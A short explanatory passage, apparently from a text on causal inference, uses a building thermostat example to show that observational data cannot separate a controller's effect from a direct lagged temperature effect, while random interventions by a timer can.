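If the engineer knows that xₜ₋₁ affects the next temperature only through the controller, she will correctly find that b is 1. But a building with a disconnected heater, where the temperature two periods back has a direct effect of 0.2, produces exactly the same data, so no test on those data can tell the two buildings apart. If a timer turned the heater up at random moments, the engineer could soon tell which building she had, because only the one with the working heater would respond.
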